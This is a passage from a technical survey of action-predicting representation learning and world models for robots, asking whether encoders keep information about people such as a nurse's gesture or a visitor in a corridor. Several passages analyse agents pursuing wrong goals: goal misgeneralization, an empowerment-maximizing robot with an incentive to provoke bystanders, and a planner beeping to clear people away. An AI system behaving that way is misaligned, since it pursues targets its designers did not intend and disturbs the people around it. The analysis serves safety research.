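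The encoder doesn't have to keep everything about the nurse. If she looks tired after a long shift, her tiredness is exogenous unless it changes how she responds to the robot. If it makes her respond more slowly to a beep, for example, it changes the effect of the robot's action and becomes part of the endogenous state.

The evidence on how multistep inverse models handle people who react to the agent is indirect. Islam and colleagues' encoder kept the position of a block that the agent could push, but a block, unlike a person, has no moods or plans. Lamb and colleagues treated the people behind their robot arm as background, so their experiment didn't test whether AC-State keeps a person's reactions.

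Keeping a reaction in the representation also doesn't make a robot considerate. The empowerment objective of Bastankhah and colleagues favours skills with easily distinguishable outcomes. In the earlier corridor example, the agent could end in three cells, which gave at most 1.58 bits. If it could also choose whether to make a bystander look up, it would have six outcomes and up to 2.58 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to provoke people, unless its designers add an objective that restrains it. Bastankhah and colleagues' experiments include no bystanders, so they don't test this.

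### A visitor in the way

Now suppose the robot either pushes forward or stays where it is, with equal probability, and it pushes too gently to move anyone. The next image shows that it hasn't moved. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it pushed is

(1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/2 if a visitor blocks the way

(1/2 · 0) / (1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1) = 0 if the way is clear

The best predictions differ between the two situations, so the encoder must distinguish them, as it did for the locked door. If a visitor is in the way half the time, the average loss is 0.35 with this distinction and 0.48 without it.

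The encoder doesn't need to record that an obstacle is a person. It can give a visitor and a laundry trolley the same label if they block the same space for the same length of time. Visitors usually move on sooner, so it can be useful for a multistep model to keep features that predict when the way will clear, such as the direction someone is walking. A single image may not show that direction. *Sensorimotor World Models* acknowledges that its encoder, which reads one frame at a time, can't capture velocities.

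People also step aside at unpredictable times, which violates the assumption of deterministic dynamics in the proofs for AC-State and ACDF. If the robot waits in front of a visitor, the next image may show the visitor still there or gone, even though the robot's action was the same. Comparing these outcomes therefore doesn't force the encoder to separate them, whereas it would if different outcomes always came from different actions.

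The calculation above still does, because "blocked" and "clear" are starting points there rather than outcomes, and AC-State uses the same encoder for starting points and outcomes. An encoder may therefore keep information about visitors who move at random, but Lamb and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Methods based on "contingency awareness" look only for what the agent controls. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a one-step inverse model that divides the screen into a grid and learns which cells best reveal the action. In the video game *Freeway*, the agent controls a chicken crossing a road but not the cars. The method takes the cell with the most weight as the agent's location and gives the agent a bonus of 1/√n for a location visited n times.

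This helped a great deal with exploration. Choi and colleagues added the bonus to a standard algorithm, A2C, and trained it for 100 million steps with three random seeds per game. It clearly did better than A2C alone on six of eight games:

| Game | A2C | A2C with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,099 | 4,260 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 6,635 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 204 |

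The cars in *Freeway* can impede the agent, as visitors in a corridor can, because a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. The bonus can safely leave out the cars because the policy still receives the whole screen. If the policy received only the chicken's location, it couldn't dodge them. Finding what the agent controls is therefore not enough to represent everything that affects that control.

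### A nurse who points

The nurse behind the window doesn't react to the robot or affect its movement, but where she points determines where the robot should go. An exact encoder removes this information, just as AC-State removed the other eight agents in the nine mazes. The closest experimental test of the consequences is the *catcher* game of Rakelly and colleagues. The falling fruit has the same role as the nurse's gesture, and agents that used the inverse model's representation played worse.

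*Sensorimotor World Models* gives a more direct example of a representation that leaves out another moving object. Its images contain one dot that the agent moves and another that moves at random. The representation has 64 dimensions, but only two of its principal components (the main directions in which it varies) carry significant variance. These correspond to the two coordinates of the agent's dot. When the agent controls both dots separately, four components carry significant variance.

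The random movement of the second dot probably contributed to this result. The method is trained to predict both the action and the next representation, and the next representation is harder to predict if it includes a dot that moves randomly. A person who paces back and forth at a steady speed would add much less prediction error, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method would remove every bystander.

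A further test used a triangle that can move and turn. The researchers trained a decoder to redraw the triangle from the representation. When the agent controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. When the triangle turned at random, the decoder drew a blur averaged over all orientations. Only the agent's set of actions differed between the two cases. Similarly, an encoder could keep a person's position, because the person may block the way, but lose the direction in which the person is pointing.

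The nurse also falls outside the categories of *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), which divides the state into three parts:

- a part that the agent controls and that affects the reward;
- a part that it doesn't control, but that affects both the reward and the controllable part later on;
- a part that it doesn't control and that affects neither.

The nurse's gesture affects the reward but not what the robot can do, so it fits none of these. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the inverse objective recovers the controllable part.

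### Reactions that the data do not show

Lamb and colleagues define exogenous variables as aspects of the world that "can never interact with the agent". By this definition, a patient who would fall if the robot bumped into him is not exogenous, even if the robot has never touched him. But an encoder learns from recorded events, and recordings without collisions don't show that the patient can fall.

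Rare events have a related problem. Take the visitor in the corridor again, and suppose the encoder ignores whether anyone is in the way. This increases the average loss by the following amounts:

| Share of steps with a visitor in the way | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.021 |
| 0.1% | 0.0033 |

In theory, any gain in accuracy is enough to make the encoder record the visitor, but in practice AC-State's penalty for information may outweigh a very small gain. The training data may also contain no collisions to learn from. If the robot bumps into someone once in 10,000 steps on average, a dataset of 14,000 steps, the size of Lamb and colleagues' robot arm dataset, has about a 25% chance of containing no collision.

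AC-State's theorem avoids this by assuming that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which would be unsafe for a hospital robot around patients. Precautions that protect patients during data collection therefore also remove the evidence that the robot can affect them. Engineers could collect that evidence in a simulator, but what the encoder learns would then depend on how accurately the simulated patients react.

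Training can also miss an effect that comes too long after the action that caused it. Suppose a ceiling camera records the robot leaving a parcel on the floor and driving away. A patient trips over the parcel 30 steps later, when the robot is too far away to intervene. If training compares images at most 15 steps apart, as ACRO's did, no pair includes both the robot's decision and the fall. Training therefore encourages the encoder to record the parcel, which moved as soon as the robot put it down, but not the patient's injury.

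*Sensorimotor World Models* provides some related evidence from a task in which the agent pushes a block. The agent moves at every step, but the block moves only on contact. The researchers used small networks to predict the positions of both from the representation, with a score of 1 for perfect prediction. For comparison, they tested a representation that they had trained by pushing its overall distribution towards a Gaussian, without action prediction.

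| Quantity | With action prediction | With the Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Block's position | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Block's orientation | 0.882 | 0.987 |

The action-predicting encoder captured the agent slightly better and the block's orientation noticeably worse. Rare contact between the agent and the block may be the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In another task, where a robot gripper handles a cube, the same method recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. Neither task includes a person or an effect that appears only after a long delay.

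### Harm outside the picture

Suppose the robot's motor wakes a patient in the next room. The patient's sleep is controllable, so it should be part of the endogenous state. But the camera shows the same empty corridor whether the patient is awake or asleep, which violates the block assumption. Changing the training objective can't recover information that is missing from the image, so even an autoencoder that reproduced every pixel would not encode whether the patient is awake.

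A history of images can help if the harm has visible effects. If a nurse hurries down the corridor shortly after the noise, the robot could compare several recent images and infer that someone woke up. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* argues that one multistep objective recovers the state if a limited history is enough to identify it, and that several other ways of adding history to an inverse model fail. In one of its counterexamples, the encoder needs three steps of history.

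If the patient lies awake and nobody comes, no history of the corridor will contain the information. The robot would need another source, such as a microphone in the room or a complaint from the patient the next morning.

### A success for one purpose and a loss for another

Researchers who want to filter out distractions often want to filter out other people. Lamb and colleagues open their paper with a person on a city street whom trying to model every shop, car and passer-by would overwhelm. A robot that only has to reach the end of the street can ignore most of them and learn from far less experience. *Sensorimotor World Models* acknowledges that its method may discard information needed for later tasks, and calls this "a feature rather than a bug".

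This view makes sense if later tasks concern only what the agent controls, but less so if someone later wants the robot to respond to people. By then the encoder may have discarded the relevant information, and adding a reward for following the nurse's directions wouldn't restore it.

Rakelly and colleagues doubt that a representation can remove most distractions and still work for any later goal. The forward objective they studied keeps everything that helps to predict the next state, and they conjecture, without proof, that no smaller representation is sufficient for every task. If they are right, discarding more than this always rules out some goals, so designers have to decide in advance which goals to give up.

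The researchers state these limits openly. Lamb and colleagues say their representation is sufficient for optimal behaviour if the reward doesn't depend on the noise, and Bastankhah and colleagues state a similar limit. Rakelly and colleagues argue that checking what information new objectives retain could help researchers predict failures, since an objective that works on simulated benchmarks may fail in a real system.

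Engineers can run such a check before the robot enters a hospital. They would label images with the nurse's gesture and train two probes, one on the original images and one on the representation. The results would show where any loss occurs:

| Probe on the images | Probe on the representation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the encoder kept the gesture |
| succeeds | fails | the encoder lost it, or stored it in a form the probe can't read |
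| fails | fails | the camera doesn't show it clearly, or the probe is too weak |

Even if one encoder succeeds, a retrained one may not. *Never Give Up* (2020), which uses a one-step inverse model to guide exploration in video games, points out that the representation may contain extra information as long as the action classifier can easily ignore it. An encoder could therefore retain the nurse's gesture by chance in one training run and lose it in the next.

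The bigger limitation is that someone has to think of the gesture and label it, so engineers can't write a probe for a need that nobody has anticipated. Disclosing what the method discards is therefore most useful to people who already know what they will want from the robot.

### Fewer false cues

A second defence of removing information concerns goal misgeneralization, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as learning a goal that looks correct during training but turns out to be wrong in use. This can happen even if the reward is exactly right. In a well-known example, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was normally at the end of a level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

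An agent can't pursue a wrong goal based on a feature that its representation doesn't contain. Suppose a robot has to stop at the lift, and a visitor always sat beside the lift during training. A policy whose input includes the visitor might learn to stop wherever he sits. An encoder that removes him from the representation prevents this mistake.

But the encoder selects features by their relation to the agent's actions, regardless of whether they are good guides to what people want. There are four possible combinations:

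| Feature that should guide the robot | Misleading feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| kept | removed | the encoder prevents the mistake |
| kept | kept | the policy may learn either |
| removed | kept | the policy can learn only the misleading one |
| removed | removed | the policy can use neither |

Goals about people can easily fall in the third row. Suppose the nurse usually points to whichever ward has its door open. The open door affects where the robot can go, so the encoder keeps the door's state but discards her gesture. Bastankhah and colleagues show, under a mild extra assumption, that their empowerment representations can discard an irrelevant variable even when a control-relevant one influences it. If the door and the gesture agree 95% of the time in training, a policy of going to the open ward will be right 95% of the time there, but only 50% of the time in a hospital where they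 agree half the time.

The coin could also belong in the third row. If the level ends as soon as the agent takes the coin, no later image shows the effect, so an inverse model can learn to predict actions without recording where the coin is. The agent's position is still useful for those predictions, including whether it has reached the end of the level. If researchers put the coin in many different places during training, an agent trained on the original images could learn the right goal, but an agent whose encoder had removed the coin could not.

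Experiments with the video game *Pong* show how another player can become a misleading feature. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), some agents trained against an opponent whose paddle always followed the ball. They seemed to use the paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, which made them likely to do badly against other opponents. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a trained agent that easily beat its opponent could no longer return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent from view.

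These results support the idea that removing misleading features can help, but an exact inverse encoder wouldn't remove the opponent. The opponent follows a ball that the agent has hit, and its returns affect where the agent can hit the ball next, so it is both controllable and relevant to control. *Pong* therefore belongs in the second row of the table, where the encoder gives no protection.

A companion that neither reacts nor gets in the way would be different. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that has to visit several places in the right order. During training, a partner bot sometimes showed the correct order and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a bot that chose a very bad order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent received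 its past rewards as an input and could in principle have used them to detect the mistake.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original study of this agent, also found that the agent would follow an incorrect demonstration and then repeat it after the demonstrator had left. The tests with human demonstrators used only one person, a member of the research team, so they show little about how the agent would respond to people in general.

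An exact inverse encoder would discard information about a partner that ignored the agent and never blocked it. This would protect the agent from bad demonstrations but also prevent it from learning from good ones. With four places to visit, it would have to find the right one of 24 possible orders by trial and error. The researchers instead trained the agent to predict the partner's relative position, which encouraged it to represent the partner.

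Removing people from a robot's view can also change the kind of mistake it makes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which a system acts incompetently in new situations, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. It argues that a more accurate model of how actions change the world reduces incompetence, but can make goal misgeneralization worse if the system's model of the reward is biased, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

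An inverse encoder keeps the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but if it discards information about what people want, the reward model can be biased. A hospital delivery robot with such an encoder could avoid every visitor, take the shortest route and still deliver the parcel to the wrong ward. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

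## World models that keep the uncontrollable part separate

Once an encoder discards information such as a nurse's gesture, it is unavailable for later tasks. The alternative is to learn both the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the world but store them separately, so that the agent can plan with the part it controls and engineers can add the rest if the goal changes. Most of this work uses world models, which predict how a scene will change after each action so that an agent can compare plans before it acts.

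### Sorting by control and by reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by whether the agent's actions can change it and whether it affects the reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

| | Affects the sunlight | Doesn't affect the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to actions | the curtain | a bird that the moving curtain scares away |
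| Doesn't respond to actions | the weather | a distant plane |

Wang and colleagues sort information into four kinds, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. They keep the kind that meets both conditions and count the other three as noise. For example, if an agent is rewarded for letting sunlight into a room, the weather affects the reward but is outside the agent's control. Opening the curtain is the best choice whatever the weather, so the decision depends only on the curtain.

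Their model has three parts, with the transition rule

p(x' | x, a) · p(y' | y) · p(z' | x', y', z, a)

The curtain belongs to x. The weather and the plane belong to y, which evolves on its own. The bird belongs to z, which may depend on everything else but influences only itself. The reward is r_x + r_y, where r_x depends only on x and r_y only on y. (Bastankhah and colleagues use y, not x, for the controllable part.)

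Some things the agent can't control still belong to x. Wang and colleagues mention the wind, which a sailor can't change but shouldn't ignore, and traffic lights, which don't move the car but affect the reward. They let the model ignore such a variable only if it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does.

The "do not disturb" sign fails this test, so a model that fits the rewards perfectly must put it in x, where the policy can use it. The reward labels provide this protection, not the separate storage of the two parts, so it covers only goals that were already in the training rewards.

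The data don't determine the split on their own, because a model could put everything in x. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the x that contains the least information about the images. In practice, they minimise

L_recon + α · (L_x + β · L_y + β · L_z)

L_recon measures errors in reconstructing the images and rewards. The other three terms measure how much information each part takes from a new image beyond what the model could predict from the previous step. The weight β is at most 1, and any value below 1 penalizes information in y or z less than information in x. With β = 0.125, used in one experiment, the penalty is eight times as large for x.

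A robot arm still ends up in x, because the model predicts y without using the action. The arm's movements would be hard to predict in y at almost every step, but in x they are predictable and add little to the loss. The method never predicts actions, so it isn't an inverse model.

### The cost of modelling the noise

Unlike PPE and AC-State, a Denoised MDP has to learn how the ducks move, because it reconstructs the whole image and predicts the next y. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, x and y had 140 numbers each, so half of the representation represented noise. A training run on one graphics processor took 12 to 36 hours for simulated bodies and 24 to 50 hours for a robot at a desk. Adding z lengthened training on one task from 23 to 26 hours and sometimes made the results worse, so the main experiments use only x and y.

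In the desk task, a robot arm works in front of a television that plays ordinary videos, while the lights flicker and the camera shakes. Pressing a green button tints the television picture green, and the reward depends partly on how green it is. Wang and colleagues reconstructed images while letting only x or only y change. The arm, the button, the desk light and the green tint followed x. The television programme, the camera's position and the room lighting followed y. The model had therefore separated what the robot controls on the television from what it doesn't.

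They also tested three simulated tasks (a running cheetah, a walking figure and a two-jointed arm) and compared the method with several others, including CURL, which Islam and colleagues also tested. Dreamer is a world model with a single, undivided representation. TIA (Task Informed Abstractions) learns a signal and a noise image and combines them with a mask. These are average scores over the three tasks, with five runs of each:

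| Images | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 801 | 849 | 770 | 417 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 | 478 |
| Video background and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 354 |
| Video background and shaking camera | 254 | 99 | 152 | 390 |

Separation reduced performance only slightly without noise and improved it a great deal with a video background. CURL did better with a shaking camera, possibly because it trains on randomly cropped images, which resemble camera shake. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which proposes a competing method, later described Denoised MDP's performance under distraction as moderate and more variable.

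### Prediction without reconstruction

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes the current image and the next one, then trains a predictor to compute the second representation from the first and the action. The predictor outputs a short list of numbers instead of an image, so it avoids the computation needed to reconstruct details such as every leaf in the background.

The difficulty is representation collapse, in which every image gets the same representation. This can happen with ACDF's forward loss alone. LeWM, a JEPA world model from 2026, prevents collapse with SIGReg, the Gaussian method from the previous section's block-pushing comparison. SIGReg spreads the representations equally in every direction.

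*Sensorimotor World Models* replaces SIGReg with a one-step inverse model. With z_t for the representation at step t, g for the forward model and h for the inverse model, the loss is

‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

In the five-cell corridor, "left" is coded as −1 and "right" as +1. A collapsed encoder has no forward error, but the best guess for a random action is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 and a total loss of λ. An encoder that separates all five cells can bring both terms to zero, so collapse is never the best solution for any λ > 0.

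The previous section's test with a randomly moving dot showed that this method removes noise instead of storing it separately. The result also held in a scene where the agent controlled four other dots.

The main experiments test planning on four simulated tasks. The agent receives a picture of a goal 25 steps ahead and has 50 steps to reach it. It searches for the actions whose predicted result lies closest to the goal's representation. The inverse loss did about as well as SIGReg on the three two-dimensional tasks. On the fourth, in which a robot arm had to move a cube, it succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for SIGReg.

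The only theorem concerns sequences of actions and doesn't cover the removal of noise. If the forward model always agrees exactly with the encoder, the learned effects of two actions combine in the same way as the real ones.

Inverse dynamics has also helped train language-model agents. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added one-step action prediction and next-state prediction to reinforcement learning and raised a small model's success rate on a simulated shopping site from 56.8% to 67.0%.

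### What SIGReg can lose

SIGReg makes a representation vary, but it doesn't determine what the representation contains. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be disastrous for a system that needs constant correction, such as a pole balanced on a cart. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small error keeps growing unless a controller corrects it.

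A system with two quantities, u and v, illustrates the problem:

u' = 1.5u + a

v' = 0.5v + a

Without correction, an error of 0.01 in u grows to about 0.58 in ten steps, while an error in v dies away. If the encoder keeps only v, the model can predict the next v perfectly. If v also has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it satisfies SIGReg, so both losses are at their minimum. But a controller that sees only v can't keep u under control.

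Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, a controller using only the representation can stabilise the system if and only if the encoder preserves every mode that doesn't die away on its own. They also prove that the loss for next-step prediction with SIGReg can reach its minimum even when the encoder discards all the unstable modes.

Their solution is a multistep inverse model that predicts all the actions between two representations H steps apart:

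(1/H) · Σ_k ‖D_k(z_t, z_{t+H}) − a_{t+k}‖²

where k runs from 0 to H − 1 and D_k is the prediction for action k. PPE also predicts a whole path, but from its final image alone.

In the example, one step isn't enough. The action equals v' − 0.5v, so a one-step inverse model can do without u. After two actions, a₁ and a₂, the values are

u'' = 2.25u + 1.5a₁ + a₂

v'' = 0.25v + 0.5a₁ + a₂

If the encoder keeps only v, the model can work out 0.5a₁ + a₂ but not the two actions separately. If the encoder keeps both u and v, the model can subtract the second equation from the first to find a₁, and then solve for a₂. Predicting both actions correctly therefore requires u.

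By the general theorem, an encoder that allows perfect prediction must preserve every direction that the agent can reach within H steps. The theorem applies when the system, encoder and inverse model are linear (the encoder and inverse model may each include a constant) and the actions are sufficiently varied. Perfect prediction is impossible if the action sequence contains more numbers than the representation.

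A second theorem explains why longer gaps favour unstable modes. Under further assumptions, the directions in which actions have the largest effect converge to the unstable ones as H grows. For example, after ten steps, a push of size 1 at the first step has changed u by about 38 and v by only 0.002.

Toso and colleagues also test the idea in nonlinear simulations, where the encoder receives images and direct measurements of the body. On the cart with a pole, they first used a controller based on a linear approximation of the learned dynamics. It failed in all ten trials when the encoder was trained with SIGReg and succeeded in all ten when it was trained with the endpoint loss. But a planner that repeatedly searched through possible action sequences succeeded in every trial with either encoder, so the SIGReg encoder had kept some information about the pole.

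The difference was larger for a two-legged walker. On average, it moved forward 9.15 metres with the endpoint loss, at most 0.66 metres with SIGReg, and 14.43 metres with a planner that had access to the true simulator. In a maze without unstable modes, one-step and endpoint losses did about equally well. The theorem guarantees only that certain information stays in the representation. It doesn't guarantee that the representation drops noise or keeps a gesture that the robot can't influence.

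### Two compartments in CF-JEPA

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) combines SIGReg with an inverse loss and divides the representation into a controllable part z_c of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part z_u of 64. Iso-Dream (Pan, Zhu and colleagues), an earlier method based on Dreamer, also used inverse dynamics to put controllable and uncontrollable changes on separate branches, with driving as the motivating example.

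The CF-JEPA loss is

L_fwd + α · L_inv + L_adv + 0.09 · L_SIGReg

- L_fwd predicts the next z_c from the current z_c and the action, and the next z_u from the current z_u alone.
- L_inv predicts the action from two consecutive values of z_c, so the inverse model is one-step.
- L_adv trains another network to predict the action from z_u, while adjusting the encoder to make that network fail.
- L_SIGReg spreads out the whole representation.

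Byrd and colleagues assume an Ex-BMDP but prove no theorem about what their method learns. They tested it on the same four tasks as *Sensorimotor World Models*. To create noise, they added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the images without covering anything important. The table shows success rates without rectangles and with two, taking the baselines' noise-free figures from their original papers:

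| Task | LeWM | *Sensorimotor World Models* | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| TwoRoom (moving between two rooms) | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

With two rectangles, CF-JEPA clearly outperforms *Sensorimotor World Models* only on Reacher, where the other encoders collapsed. The inverse loss makes collapse a bad solution, but training can still end in collapse. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the arm is so thin that it gives the encoder little to learn from.

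More rectangles widened the gap on PushT and TwoRoom. With 64 rectangles on PushT, *Sensorimotor World Models* fell to 27% and CF-JEPA to 57%. With 32 on TwoRoom, the figures were 46% and 82%.

In the cube task, the controller sends commands directly to the robot's hand. Byrd and colleagues found that success depended only on the goal picture and didn't change even when they moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. If the same was true in *Sensorimotor World Models*, its largest gain over SIGReg, on this task, isn't evidence that its encoder represents the current scene better. That gain is also relative to the paper's own measurement of 59% for SIGReg, well below LeWM's original figure of 74%.

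Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which the robot has to read its joint positions from the image. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought the cube to within three centimetres of the goal in 53% of trials, compared with 38% for *Sensorimotor World Models* and 36% for LeWM. CF-JEPA's results varied by about 14 percentage points across its three training runs, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

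It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from splitting the representation. CF-JEPA has both SIGReg and two compartments, while *Sensorimotor World Models* has neither, and no comparison includes a model with SIGReg and an inverse loss but an undivided representation. The noise was also easy in one respect, because the researchers added the rectangles to existing recordings, so the recorded actions couldn't depend on them.

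### Whether the stored information is any use

The four methods treat uncontrollable information differently:

| Method | Inverse model | Uncontrollable information | Does the policy or planner use a separate store of it? | Guarantee about what training keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised MDP | none | mostly in y | no | none |
| *Sensorimotor World Models* | one-step | mostly removed | it has none | none |
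| Endpoint inverse dynamics | multistep | no separate store | it has none | directions within reach, in linear systems |
| CF-JEPA | one-step | intended for z_u | no | none |

Keeping the uncontrollable part, y, separate has an advantage over deleting it when the goal changes. Suppose a hotel robot first earns a reward only for clean rooms, and the manager later adds a penalty for disturbing guests. If the world model has stored the do-not-disturb signs in y, engineers can give y to the policy and train it on the new reward. Until then, the policy can't learn to follow a misleading feature that is only in y. A safety monitor could read y from the beginning.

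But this works only if the store contains the sign. A Denoised MDP learns what to store largely through reconstruction, where a feature's weight depends on how many pixels it changes. A nurse's hand that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 96 by 96 image takes up about 1% of it, while a television in the background may take up much more. Wang and colleagues show that the noise part of their model captured cameras and backgrounds, which affect large areas of the image. They also tested their encoders on a new task, but that task was to find the positions of the robot's own joints, which are controllable.

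The incentive in CF-JEPA is even less specific. A constant z_u would be perfectly predictable and reveal nothing about the actions, so only SIGReg forces z_u to contain anything. As the example with u and v showed, a representation can satisfy SIGReg by encoding one quantity while losing another. Sixty-four numbers might encode passing trolleys and changing light but not where the nurse is pointing.

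Byrd and colleagues examined z_u by training a decoder to redraw Reacher images from it. The decoder drew the arm clearly from z_c but drew only a blur from z_u, which suggests that z_u holds little information about the arm. But the test images contained no rectangles, so the experiment doesn't show that z_u holds the noise. Byrd and colleagues report no probe for the rectangles' positions.

Useful information can also end up in z_u, the uncontrollable part. Without rectangles, PushT has almost nothing uncontrollable for z_u to encode, but SIGReg still forces z_u to vary. Byrd and colleagues suspect that it encoded information about the block instead. In support of this, a probe recovered the block's position and angle from z_c better after training with rectangles, with scores higher by 0.10 and 0.07, where 1 is perfect. The model trained with rectangles also succeeded in 87% of trials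 on clean images, compared with 78% for the one trained without them.

Even a perfect z_u wouldn't affect CF-JEPA's behaviour, because its planner minimises

Σ_k ‖z_c,k − z_c,goal‖

where k runs over the predicted steps. If two goal pictures differ only in where the nurse points, and this information is only in z_u, they have the same z_c and lead to the same plan. Engineers would have to add a reward or a cost that reads z_u.

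They could also go back to the original image, which contains everything the camera recorded. Separation is worthwhile only if learning a new task from y or z_u takes less data than learning it from the image. None of these experiments tests this for a goal that depends on something uncontrollable.

### People who are only partly controllable

The television at the desk was easy to divide because its tint and its programme don't affect each other. People are harder to divide. For example, a visitor might walk down the corridor on his own but step aside when the robot beeps. If CF-JEPA stores his position in z_u, it can't predict when he will step aside, because it predicts z_u without using the action. L_adv also penalises storing his position there, because his movement reveals that the robot beeped.

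If his position goes into z_c instead, z_c must also include his direction, because predicting his position requires knowing where he was heading. If he is following the nurse's gesture, z_c must include the gesture too. The controllable part then contains things the robot can't control, just as the endogenous state of an Ex-BMDP includes a door that other people lock.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem when something influences both the signal and the noise. For example, rain might make a path slippery and drive the ducks under a tree. In the version of their model with only x and y, neither part may influence the other, so the rain, the ducks and the robot's position must all go into x. They suggest that a finer division could keep the rain and drop the ducks, but leave this to future work.

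Putting the visitor in z_c also changes the planner's objective. If the goal picture shows the robot at the lift in an empty corridor, a visitor who is still there increases the distance to the goal. The planner may therefore prefer a route on which the robot beeps until he leaves, even though clearing the corridor isn't part of the task. This is an inference from the cost function. Byrd and colleagues tested no scenes with people, and they acknowledge that their model would have to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot.
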